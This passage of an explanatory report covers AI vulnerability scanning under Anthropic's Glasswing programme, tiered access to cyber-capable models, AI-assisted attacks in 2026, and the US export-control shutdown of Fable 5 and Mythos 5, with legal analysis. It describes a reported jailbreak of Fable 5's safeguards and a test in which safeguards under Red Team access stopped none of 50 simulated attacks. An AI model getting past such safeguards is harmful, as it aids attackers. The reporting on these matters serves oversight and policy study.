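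Open-source software is easier to track because Anthropic scans it directly and publishes a running count. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved some of the May figures. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, gives the November figures.

| Anthropic's open-source scanning | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
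| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports with a known patch doubled, but the number without one roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and they patched about three. Some of the unpatched reports will never need a patch because they were mistaken or trivial.

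VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, was much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by its researcher Patrick Garrity, counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in early September. KIberblick traced the difference to different definitions of a fix. Anthropic's public ledger gives 217 findings the status "fixed," while its dashboard counts 629 for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure better measures repairs, though it is still small compared with 5,087 reports.

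The two also disagree about accuracy. Anthropic says that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings were genuine. Garrity doubts this, since the ledger lists more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. KIberblick explains that the rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms checked, about 17 percent of the total, and that duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix count as genuine. The rate therefore measures whether the flaws the model reports are real, but doesn't account for the time maintainers spend reading duplicates.

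The model is worse at judging how serious a flaw is than whether it is real. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094, or 62 percent of those examined.

### Why patching is slower than finding

A model can search a large body of code quickly, but a finding protects nobody until people have done several more things:

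1. A reviewer reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
2. The reviewer checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report.
3. The project's maintainers design a patch, test it and release it.
4. Users install the new version.

The first two steps limit how much Anthropic can report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities by October and had been able to review only about 6,000.

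The third step depends largely on volunteers. In May Anthropic reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports from other people. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by then.

Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only finished patches, it is too low, because the program was six weeks old and the slow cases were still open. A low patch count in May was to be expected, since many of the reports were recent and software companies usually allow 90 days before publishing details of a flaw. By November, the recency of the reports explained far fewer of the missing patches.

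Companies that fix their own code can move faster because they don't have to convince anyone outside the company that a flaw is real. Customers of Claude Security, a commercial scanning tool, used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

The last step, installing the patch, may matter most and is the least visible. A released patch shows attackers where the old version was weak, and many organizations take a long time to update. Anthropic warned that models like Mythos Preview make this delay more dangerous because they cut the time and cost of turning a known flaw into an attack. A program that produces patches faster than hospitals and water companies can install them could briefly help attackers as well as defenders.

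### The load on volunteer maintainers

In May Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a small project that produces a widely used tool for transferring data, described five vulnerabilities that Mythos had reported as "confirmed" in curl. After hours of checking, only one low-severity flaw remained.

Anthropic also sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. It had sent 1,129 by late May and nearly 5,000 by 8 October, when it launched OSS Scanner, a formal service for sending them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says that curl received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that Stenberg had published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited a decision.

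Curl is probably a hard case for the model, because experts have examined its code for decades and left fewer flaws to find. A less carefully maintained project might get better reports. Still, when Anthropic doesn't review the reports, the maintainer has to check them instead. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

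Maintainers can choose whether to join OSS Scanner. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The advice is sensible, but it leaves out the projects with the least help.

Anthropic has also tried to support the repair work. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for patching open-source software and automating parts of the process. The fund provides credits for using Claude, as most of Glasswing's original funding did. Credits help if models can write patches that maintainers trust, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches, but credits don't pay volunteers to review those patches and take responsibility for them.

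### Who gets access now

On 6 October Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security staff fewer restrictions on its other models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the current guide for applicants, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
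| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays |
| Specialized | Authorized testing of systems such as power grids and flight software | Organizations | 25 | None |

Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie, while organizations must give their registration details. Applicants for the Red Team tier also need background checks, strong login security and evidence of the team's professional work. Anthropic normally keeps records of members' activity to look for misuse. It reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government. Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

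Todd describes a test that compared the tiers using simulated multi-stage attacks. The safeguards stopped the public model at the first request every time, and stopped 46 of 50 attempts under Defense access. Under Red Team access they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, as often as with no safeguards. For attacks of this kind, safety under Red Team access therefore depends almost entirely on choosing trustworthy members and monitoring them afterwards.

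Anthropic also offers access to Mythos 5 through security products. A customer can receive a suggested patch from the model but cannot ask it for anything else. This suits defenders who know what result they want, but is less useful to researchers who need to explore.

OpenAI runs a similar system called Trusted Access for Cyber. When it began in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity online and companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI still prohibited data theft, malware and unauthorized testing. According to the security news site Anti-Abuse, a related program called Daybreak gives defenders a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The security firm Escape joined both companies' programs within days.

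OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic's Mythos access for life scientists apply the same idea to biology, but the security programs have two advantages. A penetration tester can show written permission from the system's owner, whereas nobody can give permission on behalf of everyone an escaped virus might infect. And a software company can send customers a patch in days, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop and deliver.

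### The attacks of fall 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, a few months after Glasswing began (CyberScoop, November 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

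Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 reports a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (Newsweek, December 2026).

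The figures can't establish that the defenders' head start failed, because they cover only the attacks that happened, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the head start. Suppose cheap AI quadruples the number of attempted break-ins, while better patching halves the share that succeed. Successful break-ins would double, but they would have quadrupled without the better patching.

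The British evidence also suggests that Glasswing was working on a different part of the problem. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. Mythos Preview specializes in finding previously unknown flaws. An organization that reuses passwords or ignores old updates gets little protection from a program that discovers new flaws.

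The figures also don't show that reserving the model kept its abilities from attackers. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by six or seven months in cybersecurity, so an open-weight model might have matched Mythos Preview around October or November. The attacks that Glasswing was designed to prevent may therefore have barely started.

Data on exploited vulnerabilities are equally ambiguous. VulnCheck has tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of all flaws published in 2026 by early November, and knows of attacks using only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws first. Neither explanation has much support yet, because Todd reports that attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, about the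 same rate as for vulnerabilities in general.

A better test would compare organizations that joined in April with similar ones that joined later on how quickly they patched their systems and how often attackers got in. The partners have those records, but few have published them. Even with the records, the comparison could be biased because Anthropic chose early partners partly for their importance, which may also have made them attractive targets.

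### Did the program favor large companies?

Most of the launch partners were among the world's largest technology companies, and one was a giant bank. The research firm Forrester warned in *Project Glasswing Shows That AI Will Break The Vulnerability Management Playbook* that the program could lead to a closed system for finding and cataloguing vulnerabilities, controlled by approved partners and software maintainers. Companies outside it might learn about a flaw later than their competitors.

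The main reply is that these companies' products run on billions of other people's machines, so one repair by Microsoft or Apple protects far more users than one by a small firm. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) also presents the program as help for open-source maintainers. Jim Zemlin was not a neutral judge, because his organization, the Linux Foundation, was a partner and part of the $4 million in donations went through it. But the reply is persuasive for the first few months, when Anthropic could supervise only a limited number of users.

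That argument became less persuasive as the program continued. Smaller organizations often run old software and have few security staff, yet municipal utilities, regional hospitals and independent researchers had no tier they could readily join until October. That month Anthropic also said it had offered models and technical support to more than half of US states, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026). The two-day target for Defense access is an improvement if Anthropic can meet it.

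Defenders outside the United States have a stronger complaint. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world, and the US government helps review applicants for the highest tier. An electric utility abroad may hesitate to describe its security weaknesses to an American company working with an American agency. Anthropic has promised to extend the program's geographic reach much further. Meanwhile, foreign users benefit from patches to shared software if they install them.

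Garrity also wondered whether Glasswing was partly a marketing campaign, since Anthropic announced thousands of serious flaws with little public evidence. The company gained from the attention, and its partners became customers once their credits ran out. But Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Some of the evidence also came from outside Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistage cyberattacks, and Mozilla shipped its 271 fixes.

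In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the program had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It said this while announcing its next security program, so the admission was also an argument for doing more. Publishing how many of the 129,000 vulnerabilities the partners had fixed would answer more convincingly the charge that the program was meant for publicity.

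## What happened when governments restricted frontier models directly?

In April 2026 Anthropic itself decided who could use Mythos Preview. In June the US government overrode the company's decisions about its next two models, and customers lost access to both for more than two weeks. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, calls the government's action the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. The restriction was short, but it changed how American companies release their strongest models.

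### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. Officials would help choose those partners.

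The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. A critic writing in Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that under a voluntary system, major developers might decline to take part and the review might be too short to find the risks.

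Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release.

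The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Senior officials held a series of tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The company could face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

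Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Because it could not check its users' nationality, it switched off both models worldwide.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time." The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government was now channeling Mythos 5 to users it had picked, much as Anthropic had done in April.

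Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three promises Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for its releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal. These gaps are real, although Spencer Fane had reason to stress them because the law firm represented a customer suing over the order.

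### Was the danger serious enough?

In the June 12 letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said that the government acted reluctantly after Amodei refused, and that it wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that the government imposed the restriction only after "begging them for hours to work with us."

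Anthropic disputed nearly all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that its later tests found weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic also argued that no company can prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it used a fair and transparent process set by statute.

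Most outside commentary favored Anthropic. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team was asking what any normal defender would ask. The law professor Théodore Christakis was more cautious and wrote in *The Anthropic episode* (2026) that the order might reflect either a legitimate concern or a disproportionate response.

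Whether the shutdown was reasonable depends largely on whether someone could have extended the jailbreak. Anthropic's tests compared other models with what the jailbreak had already produced, but officials may have worried about what a better jailbreak could produce. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5. But nobody had found a jailbreak that broad in thousands of hours of testing before the launch, and the government never published evidence that anyone was close to finding one. On the public evidence, officials could reasonably demand a quick fix but not a worldwide shutdown.

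Politics also made the government's motives harder to trust. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the evidence and standards behind the order, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If the department had published standards for such orders beforehand, outsiders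 could have told much more easily whether it was treating Anthropic like any other company.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's servers. The government's legal authority therefore depended on treating access to a hosted model as an export, which takes several steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of sensitive civilian technology.
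2. The department normally puts a technology on a public list. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. It had previously sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China.
3. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. This is a "deemed export." For example, an American firm might need a license to show a controlled design to a German engineer in its California office.
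4. A foreign national who uses Fable 5 in California therefore receives a deemed export only if Anthropic "releases" the model's technology by answering.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the last step a considerable stretch. A user gets answers to questions but never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access alone to a technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

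The government's best argument is probably that foreign laboratories could copy the model through distillation. The Harvard essay counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. If the chance of laborious reconstruction doesn't make a running program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a model.

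Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things that the order might have controlled:

| Possible target | Legal footing | Whom it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Strongest, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees who handle the weights, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Users who could obtain such answers |
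| Any use of the model | Doubtful, because export law has not traditionally covered foreign use of online software | Every foreign user |

Lutnick's order seems to have aimed at the third. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. But Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt.

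The order was also weak because Lutnick cited a regulation that concerns military intelligence in a specific group of countries but applied it to foreigners from every country. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, regards "is informed" letters as familiar but the breadth of this one as unprecedented. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) sees a more general mismatch between export law, which governs the movement of things across borders, and a hosted model, which stays where it is while only access to its abilities crosses the border.

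No court has ruled on whether the government had the legal power to issue the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable 5, sued the US government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic negotiated rather than challenge the controls in court. The government could therefore send another such letter with no ruling for or against it.

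### Are model weights speech?

Requiring developers to get permission before publishing model weights might also violate the First Amendment. The Bernstein case over encryption left no lasting appeals ruling on this kind of export control, so courts would have little precedent to apply to weights.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights differ from the source code in that case because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights mostly serve as instructions for a machine. An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech." If they do count, courts would apply their strictest test to any restriction.

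A related dispute is whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the public's right to receive information and the developer's right to make editorial choices, such as those about training data. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot can express an opinion that neither its user nor anyone at its developer holds, which makes the answer hard to describe as one person communicating with another. The essay does not conclude that every AI law would be constitutional.

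Rozenshtein's distinction is persuasive for weights, because people don't read them to learn what a developer thinks. The distinction would matter less if officials withheld permission because they disliked a model's political answers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, sensibly proposes that any licensing system include First Amendment protections even though the status of weights is unclear. When courts have allowed officials to license speech, they have generally insisted on short deadlines and prompt review by a judge, neither of which the June letters provided.

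### How voluntary testing became de facto licensing

OpenAI was the next company to release a major model. On 26 June it introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default." On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad release.

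Officials also appeared to want a say over early access to future models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, describes Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Under Gold Eagle, the White House would approve which companies could use new models, according to an anonymous source. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made these choices through their own security programs. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

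The denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's account unless a government request doesn't count as pressure. Officials also had some influence later in the year, when Anthropic was working with them to review applications for its highest tier of security access.

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models. In September a coalition from the left and right called on the administration to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that large companies had read the rules while open-source developers had mostly been left out. This gives large companies an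 advantage, because small developers can't prepare for a test they haven't seen.

Outsiders have learned little since then. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, and the government gave it 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly." In early November the White House's cyber office refused to produce key documents despite an agreement it made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public record in early December therefore consisted mostly of the June order, copies of Lutnick's letters that reporters had obtained, and the companies' statements.

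Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that this amounts to licensing. He says the government now determines the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. These steps together work like a license, although no single step created one, because every developer knows what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to the secrecy, which could, for example, let officials give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election without anyone else knowing.

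In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether companies could share their models with foreign governments.

His think tank often criticizes the president, but others reached the same conclusion. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the supposedly voluntary program a de facto preapproval regime. The description fits the two known cases, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but they don't show how the government would treat a company that openly refused to take part.

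### The European Union's statutory route

The EU regulates the same kind of model through a published law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception. It also has to:

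- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce serious risks to the public
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and intrusion

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers whose models were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

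| | US government, 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Export law, and a voluntary framework | A statute for all developers that offer models in the EU |
| Which models | Two by name in June, then any that meet a secret standard | Those above a published threshold, and others that the Commission designates |
| Before release | Government access for up to 30 days | Tests by the developer, with no official approval |
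| Open-weight models | American ones reportedly exempt | Covered if they pose systemic risk |
| Stopping a model | A letter to the developer, effective the same day | The Commission can request a restriction or recall, and fine a developer that refuses |
| Challenging a decision | No hearing or appeal in the June letters | A hearing before any fine, and review by the EU's Court of Justice |

The European law is more predictable than the American system and applies equally to competitors, including a Chinese company that offers an open-weight model in the EU. It also lets developers release a model without asking first, so it is less like licensing than the American system is in practice. However, it relies heavily on companies to test their own products, and its procedures were not designed to stop a model in one evening. Its computing threshold is a crude measure because the computing needed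 to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, though the Commission can update the threshold. Nobody yet knows how firmly the Commission will use its enforcement powers, which it had held for only four months by December 2026.

### Did the June order achieve its aims?

Officials went from a warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, which no ordinary rulemaking could have matched. That speed would have been very valuable if the jailbreak had opened the way to an imminent attack on a power grid. The order also worked as a way to make a company negotiate. Within 18 days, Anthropic had trained a stricter safety classifier and promised officials earlier access to its models.

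The order was much less precise. Lutnick wanted to keep the models from hostile intelligence services but ended up taking them from everyone. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. A jailbreak of Fable 5's public safeguards doesn't explain why those partners had to lose access. A future order might be narrower. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic's privacy policy now says it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. That would help Anthropic separate foreign users from Americans, though both would lose some privacy.

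The order's imprecision harmed lawful users. By Anthropic's count, the recalled product served hundreds of millions of people. Security staff lost a tool for finding flaws, and the British member of Parliament Al Carns complained that British hospitals had been testing the model when they lost access. Most customers could switch to an older Anthropic model, which limited the damage. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total loss.

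The damage to predictability has lasted longer. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of government interventions in individual companies, made without clear rules. Lawyers now advise businesses to plan for the sudden loss of an AI model and to cover that risk in their contracts. European politicians took the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American technology. Less dependence could eventually weaken the US government's leverage, since an order to an American company has little effect on foreigners who don't use its products.

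During the shutdown, people could still get the abilities shown in the Amazon report from other models, some of them open-weight. Fable 5's full abilities were harder to replace, but only for a short time. In mid-July, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) cites more skeptical observers, who rated it equal to the best public models of early 2026. By either estimate, a permanent ban on Fable 5 would have delayed access to comparable models by months at most. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading, but could regulate it at home without stifling competition. Sacks, who had defended the June order,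 called Kimi K3 "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.
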